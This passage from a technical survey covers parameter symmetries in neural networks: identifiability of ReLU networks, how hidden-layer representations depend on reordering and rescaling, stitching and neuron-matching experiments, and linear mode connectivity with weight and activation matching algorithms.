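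In this family, the signs of the second layer's weights and biases decide whether a generic network is identifiable. It fails to be identifiable exactly when at least one of these patterns occurs:

- Some second-layer neuron has only negative weights and a negative bias. It is dead.
- Some second-layer neuron has only positive weights and a positive bias. It is always active, so it computes a linear function, and we can raise its bias and lower the output bias to compensate.
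- All second-layer neurons have a positive weight from the same first-layer neuron, and all their other weights and their biases are negative. That first-layer neuron's fold is hidden, and it can slide as in the example above.

If the signs are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, counting these patterns gives the share of identifiable networks. For two hidden layers of equal width, the share is about 53% at width 2, 85% at width 5 and 99% at width 10, which agrees with the paper's bounds. With three hidden layers, Grigsby and colleagues measured only 25% at width 5. That figure is a lower bound from sampled inputs, so it is not strictly comparable with the 85%, but such a large gap suggests that composing more layers adds much more redundancy.

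When the second layer has a single neuron, the hidden-fold pattern brings discrete symmetries as well. For example,

[[x₁]₊ − [x₂]₊ − 1]₊ = [[x₁ − x₂]₊ − [−x₂]₊ − 1]₊.

At (3, −1), both sides equal 2. The second first-layer neuron has flipped, and the first neuron's weight vector has changed from (1, 0) to (1, −1) to compensate. This cannot happen with two or more second-layer neurons, because each leaves a visible piece of fold parallel to the hidden fold, and together these pieces determine the hidden fold's direction.

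Several always-active neurons in the same layer act like a linear network, so invertible matrices can mix them as long as their weights and biases stay nonnegative. This freedom gives conserved quantities under gradient flow, similar to those of linear layers, while the neurons remain always active. Gegenfurtner and colleagues show that sliding hidden folds gives no such quantities.

The classification also yields a polynomial-time algorithm for deciding whether two generic bottleneck networks compute the same function. The algorithm doesn't extend easily to networks with wider first layers, because the outputs of those layers fill only some flat pieces of the space of nonnegative vectors, and the number of cases to check could grow exponentially.

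### Why checking adjacent layers is not enough

For deep networks with polynomial activations, one can establish that the whole network is identifiable by examining adjacent pairs of layers. Gegenfurtner and colleagues prove that this method fails for ReLU networks. They show that three layers of a ReLU network can be unidentifiable together even when the first two are identifiable together and so are the last two.

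One neuron per layer is enough to see why. Let the layers be

y = [x]₊, z = [y + 1]₊, output = [2 − z]₊.

The first two layers compute [x]₊ + 1, and only one choice of weights gives this function, up to rescaling. The last two layers, as a function of any real input y, equal 2 for y below −1, fall to 0 at y = 1 and remain 0 beyond that. This function also determines their weights up to rescaling. In the full network, however, y is the first layer's output, which is never negative, so the fold at y = −1 has no effect. The network's output is [1 − [x]₊]₊, and replacing the biases 1 and 2 by s and s + 1 gives the same function for every s ≥ 0.

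### "Some open set" and "almost all parameters"

The theorem of Grillo and Montúfar guarantees an identifiable region but gives no lower bound on its size. The region could be a tiny part of parameter space that random initialization rarely hits. A theorem about almost all parameters would be much stronger, but its simplest form would be false for networks with two or more hidden layers, because parameters that produce dead neurons already make up a positive share of the space.

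In *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026) formulate a version that could still be true. They call a parameter setting non-degenerate if its functional dimension is the maximum, which excludes all continuous hidden symmetries. An architecture is generically identifiable if, for almost every non-degenerate setting, the only other non-degenerate settings with the same function are its reordered and rescaled copies. Networks with one hidden layer have this property, but Deng and colleagues call the question open for deeper architectures.

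The sign patterns above seem to settle whether the known symmetries are the only ones for bottleneck networks with two hidden layers, at least when the inputs range over the whole space. Each of the three patterns leaves a continuous freedom, so settings with any of them are degenerate, and almost all other settings are identifiable. For wider first layers or more hidden layers, a positive share of the non-degenerate settings could still have an extra discrete copy, which no functional-dimension measurement would detect.

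Deng and colleagues settle a different form of the question, about transformations defined on the whole parameter space. They consider quasianalytic maps, which are smooth maps completely determined by their derivatives at any single point. If such a map preserves the function of every network in the architecture, it must be a fixed reordering combined with positive rescalings. The theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual ReLU networks whose hidden layers have at least two channels. It is compatible with hidden symmetries because those exist only in parts of the space. A smooth map that isn't quasianalytic could move a hidden fold in one region, with the movement shrinking to zero at the region's edge. A quasianalytic map can't do this, because if it leaves every point in some open set unchanged, it must leave the whole space unchanged.

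Hidden symmetries therefore need their own description, which *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* claims to provide. Łukasiewicz logic is a many-valued logic whose formulas correspond to piecewise linear functions. The paper proves that rules acting on one layer at a time cannot account for all pairs of equivalent ReLU networks, since some symmetries span three or more layers. It also claims to give a complete set of rules, which would be enough to rewrite any ReLU network into any other that computes the same function. Such a set would not by itself show how often a random or trained network has a hidden symmetry.

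## What the symmetries leave undetermined in hidden layers

Even when reordering and rescaling are the only symmetries of a ReLU network, its function does not fully determine its hidden layers. One can measure the remaining freedom by counting equivalent copies of the network or by counting the directions in which the weights can move without changing the function. The two counts give very different impressions of how much freedom remains.

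### Counting copies and directions

A ReLU network for classifying small images, with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 512 neurons and 10 outputs, has 669,706 parameters. The neurons in each hidden layer can be ordered in 512! ways, so the network has (512!)² orderings, about 10²³³³. The scale factors, one per hidden neuron, give only 1,024 continuous directions, or 0.15% of the number of parameters.

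The smallest GPT-2 model has about 124 million parameters and 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads of size 64. Each head allows a free choice of one invertible 64×64 matrix between queries and keys and another between values and output. Across all heads, this gives 2 × 144 × 64² = 1,179,648 continuous directions that leave the function unchanged, equal to about 1% of the parameter count. The bias shifts and the free writes along **1** add only about 65,000 more. The hidden neurons in each of the 12 MLP layers can also be ordered in 3072! ways, or about 10⁹³⁸¹.

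*Transformer models are gauge invariant* gives a higher figure for this model, 1,473,409, because it includes 293,761 directions for rotating the residual stream. GPT-2 ties its embeddings, so those rotations are available only if the unembedding gets its own matrix. The same formula gives 201 million directions for the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model, but it assumes plain attention, and LLaMA's rotary position embeddings leave 128 query-key directions per head instead of 16,384. Correcting for this and counting one scale for each gated neuron gives about 120 million directions, or 0.2% of the parameters.

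Swapping two first-layer neurons in the image classifier changes 2,594 weights and biases at once. Unless the two neurons are identical, the reordered copy lies some distance from the original, and no sufficiently small change to the weights can reach it. The scale factors can vary continuously, so each gives a direction in which the weights can move without changing the function. This is why only the 1,024 scale factors are subtracted from the 669,706 parameters to get the network's maximum functional dimension, which is 668,682 by the theorem of Grillo and Montúfar.

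The number of orderings is also less significant in a space with so many dimensions. Keeping only one ordering of each network shrinks the volume of the parameter space by a factor of 10²³³³, but so does narrowing the range of every parameter by 0.8%. Specifying one ordering takes about 7,750 bits, as much as storing 242 weights at 32 bits each.

### From a huge group to an undetermined layer

The size of the symmetry group is not a valid argument against studying individual neurons in ReLU layers. The group has a huge number of members, and they change the hidden layers without changing the function. But how much the function determines about the hidden layers depends on what those changes are, not on how many there are.

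An exact symmetry can only reorder and rescale a ReLU layer's activations. Neuron 37 may become neuron 212, with activations four times as large, but it still responds to the same inputs in the same proportions. If one neuron responds only to pictures of wheels, each of the 10²³³³ copies contains such a neuron.

In the residual stream of a transformer with RMSNorm and a separate unembedding, the allowed maps are rotations and reflections, times a scale. This group has far fewer connected components than the group of a wide ReLU layer, but its maps can mix all the coordinates. If one coordinate of the stream tracks wheels, a typical equivalent network spreads that signal over every coordinate. Interpretation therefore depends on whether the group mixes coordinates, and the group's size is a poor guide to that.

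Godfrey and colleagues prove that if every member of the ReLU group maps a given finite set of rays from the origin to itself, then each ray in the set lies along a coordinate axis, in the positive or negative direction. This is because unequal rescaling turns any other ray into infinitely many different ones. For example, multiplying the first coordinate by 1, 2, 3 and so on sends the ray through (1, 1) to the rays through (1, 1), (2, 1), (3, 1) and so on. The symmetries of a ReLU layer thus single out the neurons' axes, whereas no finite set of directions is mapped to itself by every rotation.

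### What survives each group

The table lists what equivalent networks share under each kind of change. An activation vector is the list of a layer's activations for one input.

| Allowed change | Example | Stays the same | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering | GELU neurons in an MLP | The set of neurons with all their activations; distances and angles between activation vectors | Each neuron's position in the list |
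| Reordering and positive rescaling | ReLU neurons | The set of neurons, each up to a positive factor; which inputs activate each one | Positions and sizes; distances and angles between activation vectors |
| Rotation or reflection, times a scale | Residual stream with RMSNorm and a separate unembedding | Angles between activation vectors; ratios of distances | Every coordinate; how many coordinates are near zero |
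| Any invertible matrix | Queries and keys in plain attention | The product W_QᵀW_K and all attention scores; the rank of the set of queries | Every coordinate; distances and angles between queries |

All four symmetries preserve linear decodability. A property is linearly decodable from a layer if a weighted sum wᵀx of the activations predicts it. If a symmetry changes x to Mx, the weights M⁻ᵀw give exactly the same prediction. However, researchers often penalize large weights when they fit such a predictor. A rotation doesn't change the size of w, so the penalized fit gives the same predictions. A general invertible matrix can change it, so two equivalent heads can get different scores from the same fitting procedure.

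Rescaling ReLU neurons preserves their identity but can change the angles between activation vectors. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 45 degrees apart. If the first neuron is rescaled by 10, they become (10, 0) and (10, 1), which are about 6 degrees apart. Common measures of similarity between layers, such as centered kernel alignment, are unaffected by rotations but sensitive to this kind of rescaling. Godfrey and colleagues built versions that divide each neuron's activations by their norm over the dataset and are then invariant only to reordering the neurons.

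A neuron need not have a simple meaning, even if no symmetry mixes it with other neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which studies how small networks store more features than they have dimensions, argues that asking whether a neuron is interpretable makes sense only in a privileged basis, and that even there features often don't line up with neurons.

### Surplus neurons

The function can still leave hidden layers undetermined when a network has more neurons than the function needs, because the network can use the extra neurons in ways that never affect the output. This reason is unrelated to the number of orderings. Theiss and colleagues work out the consequences for networks with one hidden layer.

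A layer can be described by its representational similarity matrix, which neuroscientists also use to compare brain recordings with models. Each entry is the inner product of the layer's activation vectors for a pair of inputs. This inner product is a sum over neurons, where each neuron's term is the product of its activations on the two inputs. Reordering the neurons leaves the matrix unchanged, but rescaling a neuron by c multiplies its term by c².

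The network f(x) = [x]₊ has one hidden neuron, with activations 0, 1 and 2 on the inputs −1, 1 and 2. Adding a surplus neuron 10[1.5 − x]₊ with an outgoing weight of zero leaves f unchanged, but the hidden layer now also contains the activations 25, 5 and 0 on those inputs.

| Pair of inputs | Entry with one neuron | Entry with the idle neuron added |
|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | 0 | 125 |
| −1 and 2 | 0 | 0 |
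| 1 and 2 | 2 | 2 |

The output is unchanged, but by this measure −1 and 1 are now by far the most similar inputs. The factor of 10 could be any number.

Theiss and colleagues show that all the symmetries they consider change the activations by adding, duplicating or rescaling neurons' activation patterns, or by undoing one of these changes. Added patterns can come from idle neurons, groups of neurons whose outgoing weights cancel, or flipped pairs like those in the three-neuron identity. However, every network equivalent to a given ReLU network has at least one hidden neuron for each fold in the function, although that neuron may face the other way. For tanh, each neuron of the smallest equivalent network appears in every equivalent network, possibly with its sign flipped.

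The overall geometry is much less constrained. Theiss and colleagues measure the correlation between a network's similarity matrix and a fixed reference, such as one computed from brain recordings. For ReLU networks, the range of correlations that equivalent networks can reach grows with width up to a limit that does not depend on the function. If the inputs are few enough and in general position, the correlation can come arbitrarily close to 1 or −1 for any reference. With 784 input dimensions, this allows up to 785 inputs. For 100 inputs, 4,949 hidden neurons beyond the minimum are enough to reach the limit.

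These results concern which weights exist, not which weights training finds. Weight decay discourages surplus neurons, because an idle neuron adds to the penalty without reducing the loss. Theiss and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the equivalent networks with the smallest total squared weight have no idle neurons, and each remaining fold counts in the similarity matrix in proportion to its strength in the function. If the folds also satisfy a linear independence condition, the matrix is unique and stays the same at every larger width. Their XOR networks meet these conditions. The proofs cover only networks with one hidden layer, and training reaches the minimum norm at best approximately.

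### Do hard tasks leave less freedom?

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, reach a more optimistic conclusion for networks with little surplus. Their theorem assumes that two networks solving the same task agree in a weak sense, meaning that at each of two adjacent layers, an affine map (a linear map plus a shift) turns one network's inputs to the activation function into the other's. Every used neuron in the earlier layer of one network then matches a single neuron in the other, up to scale. A ReLU neuron counts as used if its input crosses zero on the task's data and its outgoing weights are not all zero.

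In the proof, a used ReLU neuron in the first network creates a crease in the next layer's values where the neuron's input crosses zero. An affine map cannot remove a crease, so the second network must have a neuron that switches at the same place. Two affine functions that are zero in the same place are multiples of each other, so the two neurons' inputs are too. This extends the earlier crease argument from one network to a pair.

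The theorem also guarantees that at least a fraction m/d of a layer's neurons match, where d is the layer's width and m is the smallest number of neurons in that layer that a network of the given architecture can use to solve the task. If a task needs 100 neurons and the layer has 512, the guarantee covers about 20% of them. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that harder tasks force different networks, and even brains, toward the same neurons. They also prove versions that tolerate small errors in the affine agreement.

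Theiss and colleagues object that a harder task need not narrow the set of solutions if the network grows too, as usually happens in practice. The guarantee m/d is consistent with this objection, since it does not improve when m and d grow together. The two results are compatible because one describes the neurons that the task uses and the other describes the surplus. The disagreement is about how much surplus trained networks have, which neither theorem determines.

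### Stitching trained networks together

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed function, but two networks from separate training runs generally compute slightly different functions. Only experiments can show how much of the difference between their hidden layers is just a difference in the order and scale of their units. *Convergent Learning* (2015) was an early study of whether reordering could match the units of two trained networks one to one. According to *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026), that study found that groups of units span similar subspaces in different networks, but that the individual units within them differ.

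Godfrey and colleagues tested this by stitching. They trained pairs of small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 from different random seeds, 32 pairs in all, with an accuracy of about 91.3%. They then did the following at each ReLU layer:

1. Run the first network up to the layer and freeze it.
2. Pass its activations through a stitching map into the remaining layers of the second network, which are also frozen.
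3. Train only the stitching map, and compare the accuracy of the combined network with the average accuracy of the two originals.

If the two networks were reordered and rescaled copies of each other, a stitching map that only reorders and rescales channels would not reduce accuracy. (A channel is a convolutional network's counterpart of a neuron, one filter applied across the whole image.) In the experiment, such maps reduced accuracy by less than about 10 percentage points at all but one layer, and a general affine map barely reduced it.

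With n channels, a general linear map has n² adjustable numbers, while reordering and rescaling has only n scale factors and a choice of order. Godfrey and colleagues therefore also tried linear maps of low rank. Even a rank-one map has 2n − 1 adjustable numbers, nearly twice as many as the n scale factors, yet low-rank maps lost much more accuracy than reordering and rescaling. Because this comparison ignores the n! possible orderings, they also compared how many small balls are needed to cover each set of maps, and the rank-one set was still larger. This agrees with the bit count above, since for 512 channels a choice of order is worth only about 7.6 bits per channel. So reordering and rescaling does not succeed by having more freedom to fit.

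A direct comparison of activations gave similar results. The researchers computed a similarity score that equals 1 when two layers agree exactly up to the allowed changes. The table gives the average scores over 32 pairs at four layers.

| Allowed changes | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | Layer 10 | Layer 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering and rescaling | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Rotations and reflections | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

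Rotations score higher at every layer but still leave a large gap. The layers of two trained networks therefore differ by more than a symmetry, and even by more than a choice of axes. A general linear map can stitch them almost perfectly because it only has to supply what the second network's later layers use, which is a weaker requirement than reproducing that network's activations.

The stitching penalty may overstate the difference that symmetries cannot explain, because the search over orderings may miss the best one. The search replaced permutation matrices with matrices whose nonnegative entries sum to 1 in every row and column, which are easier to optimize. The networks were also small. A further check, in a larger network, supports the link to the activation function. When leaky ReLU replaced ReLU, the penalties stayed similar for every slope tested on negative inputs except 1, where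 leaky ReLU becomes the identity and the symmetry group becomes the group of all invertible matrices.

### Rotating neurons

If the symmetries of a ReLU layer single out its neurons, the neurons might also be easier to interpret than other directions. In 2017 David Bau and colleagues introduced network dissection, which checks whether the parts of an image that activate a unit match a labeled concept, such as an object or a texture. In one layer of the image classifier AlexNet, they found fewer interpretable units as they rotated the axes away from the neurons.

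Godfrey and colleagues repeated the rotation on three networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs: a standard ResNet-50, which applies a ReLU to the output of each residual block; a ResNet-50 trained without that ReLU; and a ConvNeXt, which also has no activation function there. Rotating the axes reduced the number of interpretable units in the standard ResNet-50, did not reduce it in the ResNet-50 without the ReLU, and increased it in the ConvNeXt.

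This is expected from the symmetry groups, because without the ReLU nothing in the architecture distinguishes the original axes from rotated ones at that point. The evidence is limited to three models, and the two without the ReLU started with far fewer interpretable units, which makes a decline harder to detect. The result is also an average over many units, so it doesn't show that any particular ReLU neuron has a clean meaning.

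### Later tests

Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested whether the differences between trained networks shrink as the networks get wider, as they might if small size caused them. They trained pairs of residual networks on CIFAR-10, at widths spanning a factor of 32, and measured how strongly the channels of each pair correlated after the best reordering. The correlation stayed nearly constant with width, and for all but the narrowest networks it was lower than the correlation between two untrained networks.

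They also extended the rotation test that Godfrey and colleagues ran on single layers. They took a trained network with 92% accuracy, rotated the first layer, froze it, and retrained the rest, then repeated this for each later layer. Retraining could not undo the rotations, and the error rose about as much as if the frozen layers had random weights. The axes of a ReLU layer clearly matter, but training does not produce one particular set of features along them.

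In networks with residual connections, the differences may come from the early blocks. Brown and colleagues trained a second network whose first two blocks were copied from the first network and frozen. The two networks' neurons then matched much better in the later layers, which the second network had learned from scratch. This held for ConvNeXt models on CIFAR-10 and vision transformers on ImageNet. Residual connections force all blocks to share one set of coordinates, so the early blocks may fix the coordinates that later blocks use.

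*Soft Matching Distance* (2023) compared convolutional networks with different seeds, architectures and training data, and found that their neurons match better than the axes produced by a change of basis. This does not contradict Brown and colleagues, because the baselines differ. Brown and colleagues compared trained networks with untrained ones, while *Soft Matching Distance* compared neurons with other directions in the same layer. Neurons can match better than random directions and still match poorly between networks. In a 2024 test on five independently trained GPT-2 models, described in *Beyond Coordinate Gauge*, only 1–5% of neurons met the threshold for being universal.

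The most recent test concerns the residual stream, where the symmetries give no reason to expect matching axes. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, recorded the activations of 12 language models on 627 sentences. They matched each axis of one model to the best-correlated axis of another on some of the sentences, then measured the correlation on different sentences. They repeated the measurement after rotating one model's stream at random. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after rotation, a small difference that appeared in all 12 pairs. An optimized rotation matched the models much better than the original axes did in every case, so most of what the models share is not aligned with their axes.

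De Varda and colleagues compared Pythia models trained from different seeds at 29 points during training to see when the effect arises. The advantage of the original axes was 0.003 before training, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and grew to 0.014 by the end, with most of the increase coming late. Pythia models have a separate unembedding, so rotations of the stream that keep **1** fixed don't change their function. Training therefore slightly favors the original axes, even though the function does not require it. The researchers suggest Adam as a possible source, as Elhage, Lasenby and Olah did earlier. Adam might lead a few MLP neurons to dominate a stream coordinate, which would then inherit their tuning.

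Exact symmetries also leave out weight changes that preserve a network's output only on the inputs it actually receives. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) studies layers whose inputs occupy only a few of the available dimensions. Suppose the second input to a layer is always one tenth of the first. A neuron whose weight on the first input is fixed at zero can still compute the same activation as a neuron that uses that input, by putting a weight ten times as large on the second. Fixing weights at zero in this way breaks the exact reordering symmetry, but two neurons can still swap activations on the data if some weights grow. If the increase is small, the same feature can appear in different neurons across separate training runs, even though no exact symmetry connects the resulting networks.

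## Matching the neurons of two independently trained networks

If two training runs produced the same network with its neurons in a different order, undoing the reordering would make their weights equal, and averaging the weights would return the same network. The stitching experiments showed that real runs differ by more than the order of their neurons. Averaging could still work after a good reordering, because the averaged network only needs to have a low loss, even if the two original networks' activations differ.

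### The loss barrier

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of two trained networks with the same architecture, and let L be the loss. The points αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂, with α between 0 and 1, form the straight line between them, and α = ½ gives the plain average. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, define the loss barrier as

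B(θ₁, θ₂) = max over α of { L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − [αL(θ₁) + (1 − α)L(θ₂)] }.

Two networks are linearly mode connected when this number is close to zero. ("Mode" is another word for a minimum that training reaches.)

An older definition, from Jonathan Frankle and colleagues in 2020, subtracts the plain mean of the two endpoint losses at every α. The two definitions agree when the endpoints have equal loss. If the endpoint losses are 0.2 and 0.4 and the loss changes at a constant rate in between, the newer definition gives a barrier of 0 and the older one gives 0.1. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) uses the older definition, so its barriers are comparable with those from the newer one only when the two networks perform about equally well. The largest excess loss usually lies near the midpoint, and many experiments test only the average network.

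L can also stand for the error rate. Halving all of a classifier's scores changes its loss but not which class scores highest, so an averaged network can have a large loss barrier and no error barrier.

### Averaging a network with its own copy

The absolute value function needs two ReLU neurons: |x| = [x]₊ + [−x]₊. Network A computes it exactly with incoming weights (1, −1) and outgoing weights (1, 1). Network B has the same neurons in the opposite order, so its incoming weights are (−1, 1), its outgoing weights are still (1, 1), and it also computes |x| exactly.

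Their average has incoming weights (0, 0) and outputs zero for every x. At a general point on the line, the incoming weights are 2α − 1 and 1 − 2α, and the output is |2α − 1|·|x|. With squared error and inputs whose mean square is 1, the loss there is (1 − |2α − 1|)². It rises from 0 at both ends to 1 in the middle, so the barrier is 1. Swapping B's neurons back turns B into A, so the average of the two networks is then also A.

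Rescaling neurons distorts the average less than reordering them does. The copy with incoming weights (2, −2) and outgoing weights (½, ½) also computes |x|, and its average with A computes 1.125|x|. Entezari and colleagues leave rescaling out of their conjecture because they expect stochastic gradient descent (SGD) to reach balanced weights but to be equally likely to produce any ordering of the neurons. The conservation law for ReLU neurons only partly supports the expectation of balanced weights, since gradient flow without weight decay preserves each neuron's initial imbalance. But two runs that draw their starting weights from the same distribution start with similar imbalances.

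### Curved paths and shared beginnings

In 2018, Timur Garipov and colleagues and Felix Draxler and colleagues independently found that curved paths of low loss connect separately trained networks. This is a much weaker property than linear mode connectivity, and it says nothing about the average. A single idle neuron is enough to produce such a path in the example above. Give A a third neuron with both weights zero, and then:

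1. Change the idle neuron's incoming weight to 1, which has no effect because its outgoing weight is zero.
2. Move the outgoing weight of neuron 1 gradually to neuron 3. Both compute [x]₊, so the output stays the same.
3. Neuron 1 is now idle. Change its incoming weight to −1, and move neuron 2's outgoing weight to it.
4. Neuron 2 is now idle. Change its incoming weight to 1, and move neuron 3's outgoing weight to it.
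5. Set neuron 3's incoming weight back to zero.

This produces the swapped network B, and every network along the path computes |x|. The straight line between the same two endpoints still passes through a network that computes the zero function. Entezari and colleagues cite a general result of this kind by Şimşek and colleagues (2021), that if a network of minimal width has isolated reordered minima, adding one neuron to each layer joins them all into a single connected set.

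Networks can also be linearly connected because they share part of their training. Frankle and colleagues trained one network for a while, copied it, and finished training each copy on a different random sequence of batches. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (Sharma, Kwok and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the results. The copies had no barrier between them if they separated late enough, after about 3% of training for a small residual network (ResNet-20) on CIFAR-10 and about 20% for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Copies that separated earlier had large barriers, except in very small networks. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) calls this procedure "spawning" and distinguishes it from the permutation method, which starts from independently trained networks. Spawned copies inherit the order of their neurons from the shared phase, so they need no matching.

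An architecture can also fix the order of its neurons in advance, for example by adding the same untrainable random weights to a layer in every run. According to an analysis by Bürgin and colleagues, two networks can then be averaged without matching when each neuron would need much larger weights to take over another neuron's feature.

### What the conjecture claims

Independently trained networks share no training steps, and nothing built into them puts their neurons in the same order. Entezari and colleagues conjecture that only this difference in order separates them. In their informal version, most solutions found by SGD belong to a set whose members' neurons can be reordered so that no loss barrier remains on the straight line between any two of them.

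The conjecture has several qualifications:

- It covers only networks above some width h, which it does not specify.
- It covers solutions that SGD reaches with high probability, not every good solution.
- It asks for a barrier of approximately zero.

The width condition is necessary. Two neurons are enough to solve XOR in either of these ways:

[x₁ − x₂]₊ + [x₂ − x₁]₊ and [x₁ + x₂]₊ − 2[x₁ + x₂ − 1]₊.

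With two neurons, there are only two ways to match the networks. Averaging the weights after either matching gives a network that outputs 0.75 on the input (1, 1), where the answer is 0, and −0.25 on one of the inputs where the answer is 1. Ainsworth and colleagues also show that the restriction to SGD is needed, by constructing solutions that SGD would not normally reach and that no reordering of neurons can connect linearly.

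The formal version is stronger than the informal one. It says that each network θ₁ in the set has a reordering Q(θ₁) for which

B(Q(θ₁)·θ₁, θ₂) ≈ 0 for every other network θ₂ in the set.

The formal conjecture leaves θ₂ as it is, and Q(θ₁) does not depend on θ₂. Sharma and colleagues point out that papers often misquote the conjecture as a weaker claim, and that they know of no direct evidence for the formal version. Reordering the neurons of both networks in the same way leaves the barrier between them unchanged, so if the formal conjecture held, θ₁ would have no barrier with Q(θ₁)⁻¹·θ₂. Training is equally likely to produce θ₂ with its neurons in any order, so two independent runs would almost always be linearly connected without any matching. At ordinary widths they are not, so the weaker, informal version is the one worth testing.

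Entezari and colleagues prove a related statement for one hidden layer of h ReLU neurons at random initialization. For a given input, some reordering of the neurons makes the output of the interpolated network differ from the interpolated outputs by at most about h^(−1/(2d+4)), where d is the input dimension and logarithmic factors are left out. The bound shrinks very slowly with width, since halving it takes 256 times as many neurons when d = 2 and 2¹⁵⁷² times as many for images of 784 pixels. The theorem doesn't cover trained networks. Zhan, Li and Wu study two-layer ReLU networks that learn from a teacher network in *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*. They find that as width grows, the barrier left after reordering falls, rises and then falls again, a pattern called double descent.

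### Three strengths of the claim

The informal version can mean different things depending on how many networks one reordering must serve. Sharma and colleagues define three properties.

**Weak linear connectivity** means that for every pair of networks A and B, some reordering of B's neurons removes the barrier between them. The reordering may differ from pair to pair. *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) uses this definition, and nearly all experiments test this form of connectivity.

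Under **simultaneous weak linear connectivity**, the same reordering of B's neurons works for the pair at every stage of a sequence, such as successive checkpoints of two training runs. Distributed training would need this for machines with different neuron orders to exchange gradient updates.

A set of networks has **strong linear connectivity** if each network has a single reordering such that no two of the reordered networks have a barrier between them. Averaging three or more networks at once requires this. Strong connectivity implies weak connectivity, because if Q(A) and Q(B) bring A and B into the common order, then Q(A)⁻¹Q(B) matches B to A.

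The weak property does not imply the strong one. Consider three networks with two inputs that compute |u·x|, where u is a unit vector at 0° for A, 60° for B and 120° for C. Each has one neuron pointing along u and one pointing the opposite way:

| Network | Directions of its two neurons |
|---|---|
| A | 0° and 180° |
| B | 60° and 240° |
| C | 120° and 300° |

When three networks A, B and C are matched two at a time, the closest match pairs A's neuron at 0° with B's at 60°, B's at 60° with C's at 120°, and C's at 120° with A's at 180°. Following these matches from A's neuron at 0° leads to A's other neuron, so no choice of one neuron order per network reproduces all three matches.

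Sharma and colleagues found good evidence that a single reordering can match many pairs of networks from two training runs. They matched two convolutional networks at the end of training and applied the same reordering to all earlier checkpoints. The error barrier was 3–8% throughout, compared with about 70% between unmatched trained networks. The same reordering also worked for networks that branched off from either run after its first few epochs.

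To test the strong property, they matched two networks separately to a third and measured the barrier between those two. The barrier fell as the networks got wider but stayed much higher than when the two were matched directly to each other. They conjecture that the strong property holds for sufficiently wide networks, but so far only this trend supports it.

### Comparing activations

Matching algorithms differ in what they compare, and this determines their cost and the data they need.

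| Method | Data | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Activation matching | Inputs, no labels | At most one pass over the training set, then one assignment problem per layer |
| Weight matching | None | Seconds to a few minutes |
| Straight-through method | Labeled training data | A training loop with a weight matching at every step |
| Optimal-transport fusion | None if it compares weights; inputs if it compares activations | One transport problem per layer |
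| Reciprocal orthogonality | Inputs, or none in a cruder version | One quadratic assignment problem per layer, solved approximately |

Most matching methods rely on solving the linear assignment problem. Given a square table of scores, the task is to pick one entry from each row and each column so that the total is as large as possible. Taking the largest entry first doesn't always give the largest total. In the table with rows (10, 9) and (9, 1), it gives 10 + 1 = 11, while the best choice is 9 + 9 = 18. Standard algorithms find the best choice in polynomial time.

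Ainsworth and colleagues describe activation matching in this form:

1. Run both networks on the same n inputs, and record the activations of a layer's d neurons in two d×n matrices, Z_A and Z_B.
2. Compute the d×d matrix S = Z_A Z_Bᵀ. Its entry in row i and column j adds up, over all inputs, the activation of A's neuron i times that of B's neuron j.
3. Solve the assignment problem for S. The result is a permutation matrix P_l for layer l.
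4. After doing this for every hidden layer, replace B's weights W_l by P_l W_l P_(l−1)ᵀ and its biases b_l by P_l b_l. The inputs and outputs keep their order, so the first and last permutations are the identity.

This minimizes the squared distance between Z_A and P_l Z_B, because P_l affects that distance only through S. For |x| and its swapped copy on the inputs −1, 1 and 2, S has rows (0, 5) and (1, 0), and the best assignment swaps the neurons back. Each layer is a separate problem, so the algorithm finds the assignment that minimizes this distance in every layer.

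That criterion differs from the loss because a neuron with small activations and large outgoing weights contributes little to S, even if the output depends heavily on it. Using correlations instead of products removes the effect of scale, and Ainsworth and colleagues found that it worked equally well. The matching also depends on which inputs are used, since neurons with similar activations on those inputs may differ on others.

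### Comparing weights

Weight matching looks for the reordering of B that brings its parameters closest to A's. A reordering does not change the sum of squared weights, so this is the same as maximizing

Σ_l ⟨W_l^A, P_l W_l^B P_(l−1)ᵀ⟩,

where ⟨ , ⟩ multiplies corresponding entries of two matrices and adds up the products.

With one hidden layer there is a single unknown permutation, and one assignment problem gives the exact answer. With two or more hidden layers, the permutations of neighboring layers multiply each other. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that the problem is then NP-hard, and that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a result within a fixed factor of the best one. They use an approximate procedure instead:

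1. Set every P_l to the identity.
2. Go through the hidden layers in random order. For each layer l, hold the other permutations fixed and compute the score matrix W_l^A P_(l−1) (W_l^B)ᵀ + (W_(l+1)^A)ᵀ P_(l+1) W_(l+1)^B. The first term compares incoming weights and the second compares outgoing ones.
3. Solve the assignment problem for this matrix, and make the solution the new P_l.
4. Repeat from step 2 until nothing changes.

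The total never decreases and there are only finitely many permutations, so the procedure stops. But it can stop too early, even when B is just A with its neurons reordered. Suppose A has two inputs, two hidden layers of two ReLU neurons and two outputs, with weight matrices I, diag(2, 1) and I. Let B be A with the neurons swapped in both hidden layers, so its middle matrix is diag(1, 2). The total starts at 4. Swapping the neurons back in only one layer lowers it to 2, while swapping them back in both raises it to 9. The procedure changes one layer at a time, so it never leaves the starting point. Activation matching would solve this example because it treats each layer separately and would find a perfect match in both.

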